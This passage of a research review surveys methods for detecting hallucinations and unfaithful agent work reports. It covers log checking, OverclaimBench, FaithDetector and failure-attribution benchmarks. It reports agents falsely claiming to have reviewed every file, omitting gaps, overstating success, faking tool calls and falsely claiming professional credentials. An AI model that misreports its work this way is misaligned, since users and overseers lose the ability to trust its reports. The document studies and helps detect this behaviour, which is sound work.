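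*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) tested this approach on real conversations. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 800 chatbot answers from 2023, and annotators found hallucinations in 251 of them. Each of six open models received only the user's question and the chatbot's answer, and had to reply with a single label. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

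| Judge | Hallucinations missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 8% |

The most sensitive judge missed 28% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 28% of the sound answers. Majority voting didn't improve on this, as the best combination of three models missed 34%. This suggests that the judges often made the same mistakes.

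These figures are a poor guide to newer models. The judges were fairly small and had to answer with one label, with no room to reason, so a leading model today would probably catch more. But nearly half of the conversations came from Vicuna-13B, a weak chatbot by current standards, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a current model's. The benchmark also counts answers that don't address the question as hallucinations. These "input-conflicting" cases make up about a third of the total, and a judge can often recognize them without knowing any facts.

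### Judging a mental-health chatbot

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, report much higher miss rates. They collected 4,418 responses from mental-health chatbots, and human reviewers labeled 87 of them as hallucinated. The judge models received the user's message and the chatbot's response, again without sources, and rated hallucination from 1 to 10. The researchers also tested SelfCheckGPT and SAC3, another consistency-based method.

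| Detector | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.7% |
| o3 | 92.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 82.8% |
| SAC3 | 100% |

The paper attributes the 90.7% to "GPT models" in general, but its results table gives that figure only for GPT-4o mini. A strict threshold can't explain the figure, because the researchers used the lowest threshold they tried, a score of 2. SAC3 flagged nothing but was still 90% accurate, because most of the responses in its test were sound.

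In one example from the paper, a chatbot began its answer with "As a licensed mental health professional", which was plainly false. The judge gave the response a hallucination score of 2 and called it "mostly accurate". It seems to have assessed the medical advice and largely overlooked the chatbot's claim about itself.

These rates are uncertain. With only 87 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's miss rate runs from about 83% to 95%. The accuracy figures imply that the detectors weren't all tested on the same mix of responses, so small differences between the rows mean little. People also found the task hard. Even after Hussain and colleagues excluded the weakest annotators, the remaining individuals averaged an F1 of only 0.54 against the final labels, and licensed mental-health providers averaged 0.43. Some of the judges' misses may therefore be disagreements about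 what counts as a hallucination.

A classifier that used only statistics such as response length and the number of hedging words, with no language model, missed 36% of the hallucinated responses. This suggests that those responses had a recognizable style, which the judges weren't told to look for. On another dataset, giving GPT-5 eight labeled examples raised its F1 from 0.23 to 0.52. Current models might do considerably better with similar guidance, but the study tested none released in 2026. A newer judge isn't automatically a safe choice, since in this study GPT-5 caught only slightly more than GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model.

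### Why agreement means less inside an agent

Repeated sampling has a further problem in agent work, because each step starts from text that earlier steps produced. Suppose the researcher agent in the Boeing example is asked ten times for the company's costs, and answers $71.2 billion five times and $63.1 billion five times. The semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, a clear warning. But nobody measures it, and the agent passes on $71.2 billion.

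A detector now resamples the writer agent ten times, each time from the same notes, with the same wrong figure and no filing to check it against. All ten drafts will probably repeat $71.2 billion, so the entropy is zero. The detector should be estimating the probability of the claim given the question, but it is estimating the probability given both the question and the earlier error. Agreement between the samples shows only that the writer copies its notes reliably.

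Two studies of long answers offer indirect evidence. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that, in small Qwen models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. These follow-on claims made up nearly four-fifths of all unsupported claims, so the detector was weakest on the most common kind of error. The study did not compare the same claim with and without an earlier error, so it shows that later errors in a run are harder to detect, but not that the earlier errors are the reason.

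To compute semantic entropy for each name or date in an answer, Obeso and colleagues gave the model all the text up to that point, including any errors, and sampled ten continuations. This method missed 61% of hallucinated details in Llama 3.3 70B's long factual answers, compared with 45% in short trivia answers. Errors in the earlier text could explain part of that gap, but long answers differ from trivia in many other ways.

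Neither study tested agents, so the claim that an agent's samples will agree on an inherited error is an inference. It is fairly safe when a later step can only copy a figure, but weaker when the step can search again or when the model has enough information to detect the mistake.

Probes and plausibility judges may have similar trouble. A model copying a wrong figure from its notes may have much the same activations as one copying a correct figure, because it isn't inventing anything at that moment. A plausibility judge can compare a figure only with what it learned in training, so it may also flag a correct figure that is newer than its training data.

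Resampling is more informative if it starts before the error. A developer can rerun the step that first produced the claim, or the whole task, and compare the results. But ten runs of a task cost about ten times as much as one, and they may still produce the same wrong figure if they all find the same inaccurate page.

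## Can an agent's account of its own work be checked against its logs?

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report on what it did. It might claim that it read every file and fixed the bug, and that all the tests pass. The software that runs the agent normally logs every tool call and its result, so a detector can often check these claims against the log. The detector then doesn't need to search for outside sources, which wouldn't cover the agent's own work, or guess from a model's uncertainty.

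People often read only an agent's report of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what the agent had done.

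### From a report to a verdict

The detector first extracts a claim from the report. It then works out what the log would have to contain to establish that claim, searches for it, and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. These examples come from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.)

| Claim in the report | Evidence needed | What the log contains | Verdict |
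|---|---|---|---|
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | A command that posts the comment | That command | Supported |
| "Pushed changes to remote" | A command that uploads the changes | File reads, edits and a status check, but no upload | Contradicted |
| "All tests pass." | A test run on the final code, with its results | Text searches of the test files, but no test run | Undecidable |

A complete log shows whether the agent took an action, so if it contains no upload, the agent didn't upload anything. Similarly, the claim "I did not modify the config" is supported if the log records no change to that file. The claim that the tests pass is about an outcome. If the agent didn't run the tests, a detector should flag the claim even though the tests might pass, because the agent had no evidence for it. In these sessions, about 63% of claims were about actions, 32% about outcomes and 5%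 about things the agent hadn't done.

### Did the agent read every file?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, OverclaimBench, that asks agents to review a set of files and report how they scoped the review, a claim that can be checked particularly well against logs. The five tasks are checking 240 mathematical proofs, planning a software team's work from 519 documents, and reviewing three code collections of 100 to 221 files. Each set fits within the context window of every proprietary model tested, so agents using those models could read every file.

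The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A script counted a file as touched if the output of any tool call, including a subagent's, contained at least one line found in no other file. For incomplete runs, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files to decide whether the agent had admitted the review was incomplete, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a full review.

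Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user, either by falsely claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the untouched files (27.5%). In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and then reported that it had read them all "in full".

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
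|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but in more than half of its runs it didn't mention the gap in its work. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. A detector that only checks each claim in a report can't catch such omissions. It has to compare the log with both the report and the task.

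The test for "touched" is very lenient, since reading one line of a file is enough. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol read 57% of the lines in the proof files but reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark counted this as a complete review. The benchmark therefore misses many overstatements. On the other hand, the researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so 67.9% is not an estimate for everyday work.

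The judge's role was fairly narrow, since the script had already established which files were untouched. The researchers had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate, since it could misread a phrase the same way every time.

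Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Whether agents reported a defect depended mostly on whether they had read the evidence for it. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others. A false claim of full review doesn't cause the misses, but it harms users by giving them no reason to check the work again.

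### Requiring or prohibiting subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the files among subagents would get them all read. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
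| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

The researchers emphasize that incomplete reviews became more likely to mislead. But there were far fewer of them, so the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. Requiring subagents is therefore better for users overall, although any remaining gap is less likely to be discovered. Agents may be passing on subagents' claims without checking them, as Anthropic has observed in Opus 5, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

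### Unfaithful reports in real work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also used SWE-chat. They first collected claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They could classify 339 of these claims, some in more than one category.

| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
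| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "All changes are in place" when part of the page still had the old controls |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Reporting a new version as healthy when the health check applied to the old one |

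These shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so subtler kinds may be underrepresented. The researchers left out another 56 of the 395 claims they collected (14%). The agent had conceded a problem with these too, but the records didn't show enough about the state of the work to settle them.

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update still had conflicts. A detector that checked only for a successful upload would have accepted the report.

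To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports, regardless of whether a user had complained. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

They then built FaithDetector, which gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model identifies the claims, compares them with the record using the categories above as a guide, and returns a verdict and evidence for each. As a baseline, they gave the model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

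| | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Open question to the same model | 40.3% | 4.2% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, so FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and asking the open question missed about 195. The way a developer asks a model to check a report evidently has a large effect on how many unfaithful claims it misses, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the categories from that of the rest of the procedure.

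The 13% miss rate may be too low. The researchers left unresolved claims out of the scoring, and an unfaithful claim the annotators overlooked can't count as a miss. They also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Some false alarms came from demanding too much evidence. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had confirmed afterwards that the file existed. Creating that file is a normal effect of the command, and the annotators accepted the claim.

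### Lenient judges

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with a model judge. They used fixed rules to match claims that named a file or command, and sent the unmatched claims to a model along with the session's candidate actions. In a hand-coded sample of 99 claims sent to the model, 63 were unsupported, and the model accepted 37 of those, a miss rate of 59%. It also rejected 7 of the 36 supported claims. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.185. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims.

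*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers a likely reason for this leniency. The study used simulated customer-service tasks in which a database showed whether the agent had made a booking or issued a refund. Judges that read the full record were more likely to mark a task as complete if the agent used confident wording such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had completed it. Across five judge models and several prompts, the AUC for separating false claims of success from real successes never exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the exact requirements of the task.

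A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It learns what false claims of success tend to look like but doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it may fail on an agent that writes differently. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current models, and FaithDetector's results suggest that a newer model with better instructions can do much better.

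### Inspecting the code

Some claims are easier to check against the work's output than against a log. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten announcements by a coordinating agent that it had fixed a specific defect in a specific file. The agent was one of 19 on a platform, and the others could read and rely on its announcements.

In four of the ten cases, Lei and Lei didn't find the described fix in the named file. In two of those, the relevant code was in a different file, so the agent may have made the fix and only misreported its location. In the third, the code was in a file of the same name outside the folders they searched. They couldn't reproduce their verdict on the fourth, because the code was in the folders they searched and they hadn't recorded which rule it had failed.

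With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%. All ten come from one system, whose coordinating agent Lei and Lei operate themselves. They inspected the code without running it, so even the six confirmed fixes might not work. Three claims failed a test requiring the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement, which is strange because an agent would normally make a fix before announcing it. The study usefully illustrates how to check such claims, but it provides little evidence of how often they are false.

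### Real numbers in the wrong place

Agents that write research papers make a subtler claim about their work when they report that a certain experiment produced a certain number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. Of the 256 numbers, 158 were traceable to the right result, 53 were unsupported, and the other 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results.

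Only 6 of the 53 unsupported numbers were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but came from a different experiment, measure or run. One paper, for example, presented a standard deviation as an average error. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but misattributed. Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check, and in their sample it accepted nearly all of the unsupported ones.

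Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper (C) with the words that label each matching entry in the result files (E):

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels. If C has eight words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3 ÷ √(9 × 8), or 0.35. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers, which for 0.4583 lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than every altered number.

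In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files. The best match scored 0.11 and was a configuration setting, so the checker was right not to certify the value as an experimental result.

| Method | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | Traceable numbers not accepted, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the result files | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the best-matching entries | 19 | about 8 |
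| Checker | 7 | 80 |

The checker misses 13% of the unsupported numbers, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also fails to certify half of the traceable numbers in the sample, and about two-thirds once the researchers adjust for their sampling. Most of the numbers it doesn't certify are therefore traceable, and treating "not verified" as "false" would reject a lot of sound work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

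### When the log isn't enough

A log can show that a test passed without showing that the test was adequate to support the agent's conclusion. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin for a coding tool and tested its startup with a stand-in for the real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

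Other claims describe work that leaves no trace in a log. A log may show that a file's contents reached the model, but not that the model considered them carefully. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check, in some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. In those runs the model also reported checking the argument line by line, which no tool log could confirm or refute.

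The log also has to be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI agents, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The system in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) guards against this by recording commands separately, in a folder the agent can't alter, and comparing them with the agent's account. The comparison would expose an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

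*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each tool call. The software that runs the tool records facts such as the number of results and signs the receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the detector flags the claim. Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

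The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of sound responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%, so the miss rate may be closer to 13% than 9%. It could well be higher on real errors, which are often less clear-cut than planted ones.

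Even an authentic, complete log can be misleading if a tool describes its results badly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. For the year 1920, the assistant's search tool returned 20 documents under the heading "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. An agent that reported 20 documents in total would be wrong, even though its claim would agree with the log.

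Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on misleading tool output of this kind and had three models check each one against the output. The models accepted the answers in all 90 checks. When the output included the missing limits, totals or uncertainties, the models rejected the same answers in all 90 checks.

Jeffries also tested the checking models on 46 false answers that agents had written, giving them the missing facts alongside the original output. The models still accepted 61% of the answers when asked whether each was supported, but none when asked whether it was correct. So extra facts may not help if the detector is still asked to judge the answer against the flawed output. Correcting the output can prevent the false claim in the first place, because the agent reads it too. In cases like the 1920 search, clearer wording reduced the share of agents' answers that presented the number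 of documents returned as the archive's full total from 62% to zero.

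## Can a reviewer of the whole record find where the work went wrong?

Checking an agent's report against its log can show that a claim is wrong without showing where the error began. A reviewer has to read the whole log to find the origin, including steps left out of the report. A developer who knows where an error began can rerun the task from that step, or repair the tool or prompt that caused it. The reviewer is usually a language model because logs can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

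Researchers test such reviewers on three tasks, shown here with the correct answers for Singh and Pawar's Boeing example.

| Task | Correct answer | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the trajectory is unreliable | It is | Withhold the report |
| Mark every faulty part | The researcher's cost figure, the analyst's 8.3% rise, the writer's sentence and the reviewer's approval | Remove or recheck each part |
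| Name the first fault | The researcher's cost figure | Correct it and rerun everything after it |

Models are much better at detecting that something is wrong than at locating it. Naming the responsible agent, as Hirsch and colleagues did for citation errors, is easier than identifying the exact step. An agent may act many times in one trajectory, so a reviewer can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

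### The step responsible for a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues' *AgentHallu* defines the responsible step with a counterfactual. Take a trajectory with a wrong final answer, replace one step with a correct version, and let the agent continue from there. If the new answer is right, the replaced step is a candidate, and the responsible step is the earliest candidate:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

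Here y(τ) is the final answer of trajectory τ, y* is the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory continued from a corrected step t. The word "earliest" is necessary because correcting a later step can also make the final answer correct. Fixing both figures in the writer's draft on Boeing would have produced a correct report, but the error began with the researcher.

Some trajectories have no responsible step under this definition. If two unrelated errors would each make the final answer wrong, correcting only one may leave it wrong. A trajectory that reaches the right answer also has no responsible step, no matter how weak its evidence is.

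Ten annotators read the trajectories and applied the definition. Language models given the correct answer first wrote out a way to solve each problem and suggested a responsible step. The annotators checked the suggestion and traced inherited errors back to their source. They initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time and settled their differences by discussion.

### How often models name the right step

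Liu and colleagues gave 13 models the full trajectories and asked each whether the answer was hallucinated and, if so, which step introduced the error. The table shows, by type of error, how often the models named the right step in the 443 hallucinated trajectories.

| | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
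| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 30.5% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.3% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
| Average of 5 proprietary models | 26.9% | 34.6% | 54.9% | 47.9% | 11.6% | 35.7% |
| Average of 8 open models | 5.8% | 11.0% | 13.9% | 17.0% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Random guessing | 9.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |

Tool-use errors were the hardest for the five proprietary models, whose average score was 11.6%. (The paper's introduction mistakenly attributes that score to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.) These errors include leaving out a necessary call, passing the wrong argument and making an unnecessary call. Often the record contains no false sentence, so the reviewer must track how each call changed the system. In one case, an agent issued a command it didn't need, to release a car's brake pedal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the trajectory sound.

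The overall scores depend on both detecting a hallucination and locating it, because a model that doesn't flag a trajectory can't name its faulty step. GPT-5 missed about 36% of the hallucinated trajectories and flagged the other 64%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's published scores imply that it flagged about 81%. Dividing each model's step accuracy by the share it flagged shows that both named the right step in about 51% of the hallucinated trajectories they flagged. Gemini's lead in step accuracy therefore comes from flagging more trajectories, but it also flagged about 52% of the sound ones, compared with GPT-5's 17%.

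A reviewer that picks the wrong step may pick a later one, where the error is easier to see. This happened in three of the five cases that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. In one, an agent looking for the publisher of a paper guessed Elsevier in step 1, while drawing up its plan, and its searches never confirmed the guess. The reviewer, Qwen3-32B, picked step 4, where the agent stated its conclusion. In another, a misleading search snippet in step 3 suggested that Sweden had won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics, but the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the final answer. A developer who followed either diagnosis would have fixed a step that only repeated the error.

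Longer trajectories made the task harder. GPT-5 identified the right step in 40.3% of cases with at most five steps, but in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Some decline is inevitable, because a random guess has a 20% chance of being right with five steps and about a 9% chance with eleven.

Accuracy rose when the reviewer read the trajectory one step at a time, from 32.7% to 42.7% for GPT-5, from 19.0% to 35.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 21.2% to 31.2% for Qwen3-32B. In this version, the reviewer sees the trajectory up to a certain step, says whether that step introduces an error, and moves on if it doesn't. Until it reaches the final answer, it can't blame that answer for an earlier mistake. But the procedure stops at the first flag, so one false alarm on an early step ends the search. It also used more than three times as many tokens with GPT-5, and it didn't consistently improve detection.

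None of these figures are rates for ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues selected difficult cases. Before annotation, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge every trajectory, and removed those on which all four agreed on both the verdict and the step. This removed the cases that all four would have got right. Those four were also among the 13 models tested, so they would probably score higher on an unfiltered sample, but the study doesn't show by how much. The filter also removed any case in which all four made the same mistake, so the benchmark may underrepresent errors that models tend to share.

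### Right answers that rest on unsupported claims

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, labeled faults whether or not the final answer was wrong. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks on 465 research questions, which produced 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work with a single local aim, such as finding a candidate or checking a source.

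A span counts as faulty if it makes, reuses or builds on a judgment that is wrong, unsupported or premature, and that judgment affects how the agent reaches its answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected don't count. Two language models proposed faulty spans for each trajectory, and two experts checked the proposals against the full record.

At least one faulty span appeared in 97.3% of the trajectories with a wrong answer and 36.9% of those with a right answer. Because 67.7% of all trajectories contained a fault, these percentages imply that just over a quarter of the faulty trajectories still ended in the right answer. A developer who only compares final answers with an answer key would miss the faults in these trajectories.

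Only 2.9% of retrieval spans were faulty, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of spans in which it wrote its final answer. This suggests that a check is most useful where an agent commits to a conclusion. All three models are more than a year old, so the rates may be lower today.

In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a right answer rested on an unsupported claim. The question asked for the title of an essay that a history PhD candidate wrote in 2008 about a 19th-century conflict. One clue was that the essay's author gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019.

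| Span | What happened | Faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main agent decided to start with the talks and delegated the search to a worker agent | No |
| 2 | The worker's instructions listed sources to search, such as CVs, faculty pages and event announcements | No |
| 3 | The worker reported a comprehensive search and named the historian Alexis Peri as a match with seven talks. The record contains no searches by the worker, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege | Yes |
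| 4 | The main agent adopted the claim and wrote as if it had also confirmed Peri's education, the essay and its acknowledgments | Yes |
| 5 | The final report gave the correct title and repeated that the agent had independently verified every condition | Yes |

The worker may have run searches that the log didn't record, but the main agent had only the worker's report as evidence for the seven talks, and nothing in the record justified the phrase "independently verified". Under AgentHallu's definition, this trajectory is sound and has no responsible step. Many of the models given it with a simple prompt also marked no faults, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the correct final answer. GPT-5.4 marked all three faulty spans.

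### Auditing claims instead of steps

Wang and colleagues built an auditor, DRIFT, that follows claims through a trajectory instead of judging each span separately. A prompted language model carries out each of its three stages.

1. The model builds a ledger of the claims that matter to the answer. For each claim, it records where the agent introduced it, where later work first depended on it, and which spans reused it. A name typed into a search box is only exploratory, but a name that the agent treats as settled is a commitment.
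2. The model looks in the trajectory for evidence and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Support is weak if, for example, the agent read only a search snippet.
3. The model traces what the agent did with each poorly supported claim. It marks a span as faulty only if the agent committed to the claim there, reused it or put it in the final answer.

Between the support check and the final trace, specialist prompts can also examine particular kinds of claim, such as calculations or a person's identity.

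In the Peri case, the ledger would contain the claim about seven talks, introduced in span 3 and reused in spans 4 and 5. The support check would find no evidence for it, and the trace would mark all three spans. With Claude or DeepSeek as the underlying model, DRIFT marked exactly those three.

Like other detectors that compare claims with evidence, DRIFT does not flag a claim that accurately repeats a false web page, unless another page in the trajectory contradicts it.

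Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on TELBench, a set of 1,000 of their annotated trajectories, 600 easy and 400 hard. The hard ones are longer, or have subtler faults and more harmless exploration around them. The table compares DRIFT with the same model given a single prompt to read the trajectory and list the faulty spans.

| Model and method | Faulty spans missed, easy | Faulty spans missed, hard | First fault named, all cases |
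|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single prompt | 78% | 87% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT | 33% | 59% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4, single prompt | 66% | 77% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4, DRIFT | 37% | 64% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, single prompt | 77% | 89% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DRIFT | 41% | 69% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single prompt | 67% | 77% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, DRIFT | 42% | 65% | 19.9% |

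DRIFT roughly halves the misses on easy cases for two of the four models, but at its best it still misses a third of the faulty spans in easy cases and nearly three-fifths in hard ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% of the spans it marked in easy cases were faulty, compared with 30% for the single prompt, so it isn't reducing misses by flagging indiscriminately. Doing more work doesn't by itself explain the gain, because Codex and Claude Code, two general-purpose coding agents given the same task, helped some models slightly and made others worse.

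The comparison may still make DRIFT look better than it is. The single prompt includes an instruction to "prefer a sparse set" of faulty spans, which encourages misses. Every trajectory in TELBench also contains at least one fault, so the test can't measure how often DRIFT would flag a sound trajectory.

DRIFT's best overall score for identifying the first fault was 24.1%, which combines 32.2% on easy cases with 12.0% on hard ones. In easy cases, it found most of the faulty spans but usually didn't identify the earliest one. DRIFT may therefore help a person decide which parts of a trajectory to reread, but a system that automatically restarted the work from the span DRIFT picked as the first fault would usually restart from the wrong place.

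### Newer models and longer logs

Stronger models haven't clearly solved the problem. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 33 TELBench trajectories to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 identified the first harmful span in 6 of them (18.2%) and Opus 4.8 in 3 (9.1%). The 33 logs have a median length of 39,000 tokens, while Wang and colleagues' single prompt used about 6,000 tokens per trajectory with GPT-5.4, so these scores don't show that the newer models are worse than those Wang and colleagues tested.

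Raj and colleagues argue that reviewers fail on long logs because they settle on a plausible explanation before reading all the evidence. In a method called Continual Search, they prompt the reviewer three more times to challenge its current answer by looking at material it hasn't examined. On the 33 TELBench cases, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 6 to 8 and Opus 4.8's from 3 to 5, but gains of two cases could easily be chance.

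Results on TRAIL, a set of 148 logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens, are more convincing. The score is a weighted F1 for identifying the types of error in each log.

| Method, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Weighted F1 | Cost per log |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.482 | $1.59 |
| Four separate readings and a majority vote | 0.430 | $6.52 |
| Vote by a panel of four models | 0.431 | $4.73 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 |

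Just asking Opus 4.8 to reconsider its answer scored 0.488. Continual Search beat that in all four runs, so the improvement probably comes from reading more of the log. Voting cost more but made the results worse, perhaps because all the voters can overlook the same distant evidence.

In one of Raj and colleagues' cases, the reviewer changed its conclusion after reading more files. An agent had to schedule an event, email a friend about it and act on the reply, but no reply came. The reviewer first concluded that the agent had given up after about three seconds. It then opened a configuration file and a console log, and found that the agent had waited for the full 180 seconds of simulated time. The test environment had failed to deliver the reply.

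When a log is short enough to read in full the first time, more questioning can reduce accuracy. On Who&When, a set of 126 trajectories with a median length of 2,400 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 43.7% under Continual Search. Because the model had little left to read, the prompts mainly pressured it to change its answers, including correct ones.

In a larger test from November, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in real trajectories in English and Chinese by altering one turn in each and adjusting the later turns to fit. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had to determine whether a trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, where it began.

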